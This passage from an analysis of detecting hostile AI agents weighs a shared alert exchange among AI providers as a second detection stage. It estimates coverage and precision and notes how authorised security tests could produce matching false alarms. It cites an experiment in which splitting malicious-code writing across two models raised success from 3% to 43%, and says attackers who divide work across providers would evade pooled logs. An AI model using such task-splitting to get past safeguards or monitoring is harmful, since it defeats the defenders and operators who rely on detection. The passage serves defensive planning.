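Shared developer logs could provide the independent second stage that the two-detector estimate needs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for alerts and an exchange where AI companies, cloud platforms and others pool signs of hostile agents. A network operator who noticed a suspicious session could ask whether any provider had seen matching requests. Errors in the two records would usually have different causes.

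Such an exchange covers only the providers that take part. If the second stage is a match in the pooled logs, and half of all attackers run their own models or use a company outside the exchange, the two stages would catch about 25% of attacks instead of 49%. Precision would fall from 47% to 31%, even if the two stages' errors were independent.

Attackers who divide the work among providers would be harder to match, even in pooled logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 3% when they used either model alone.

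Legitimate security testing could also make the two stages' false alarms less independent. A hired tester who uses an AI agent produces suspicious traffic on the client's network and suspicious requests in the provider's logs, so both stages would raise the same false alarm. If a tenth of the first stage's false alarms came from such tests, precision would be under 1% again. The exchange would need an up-to-date register of authorised tests, though it could also lead staff to dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's staff did with the port sweep in June.
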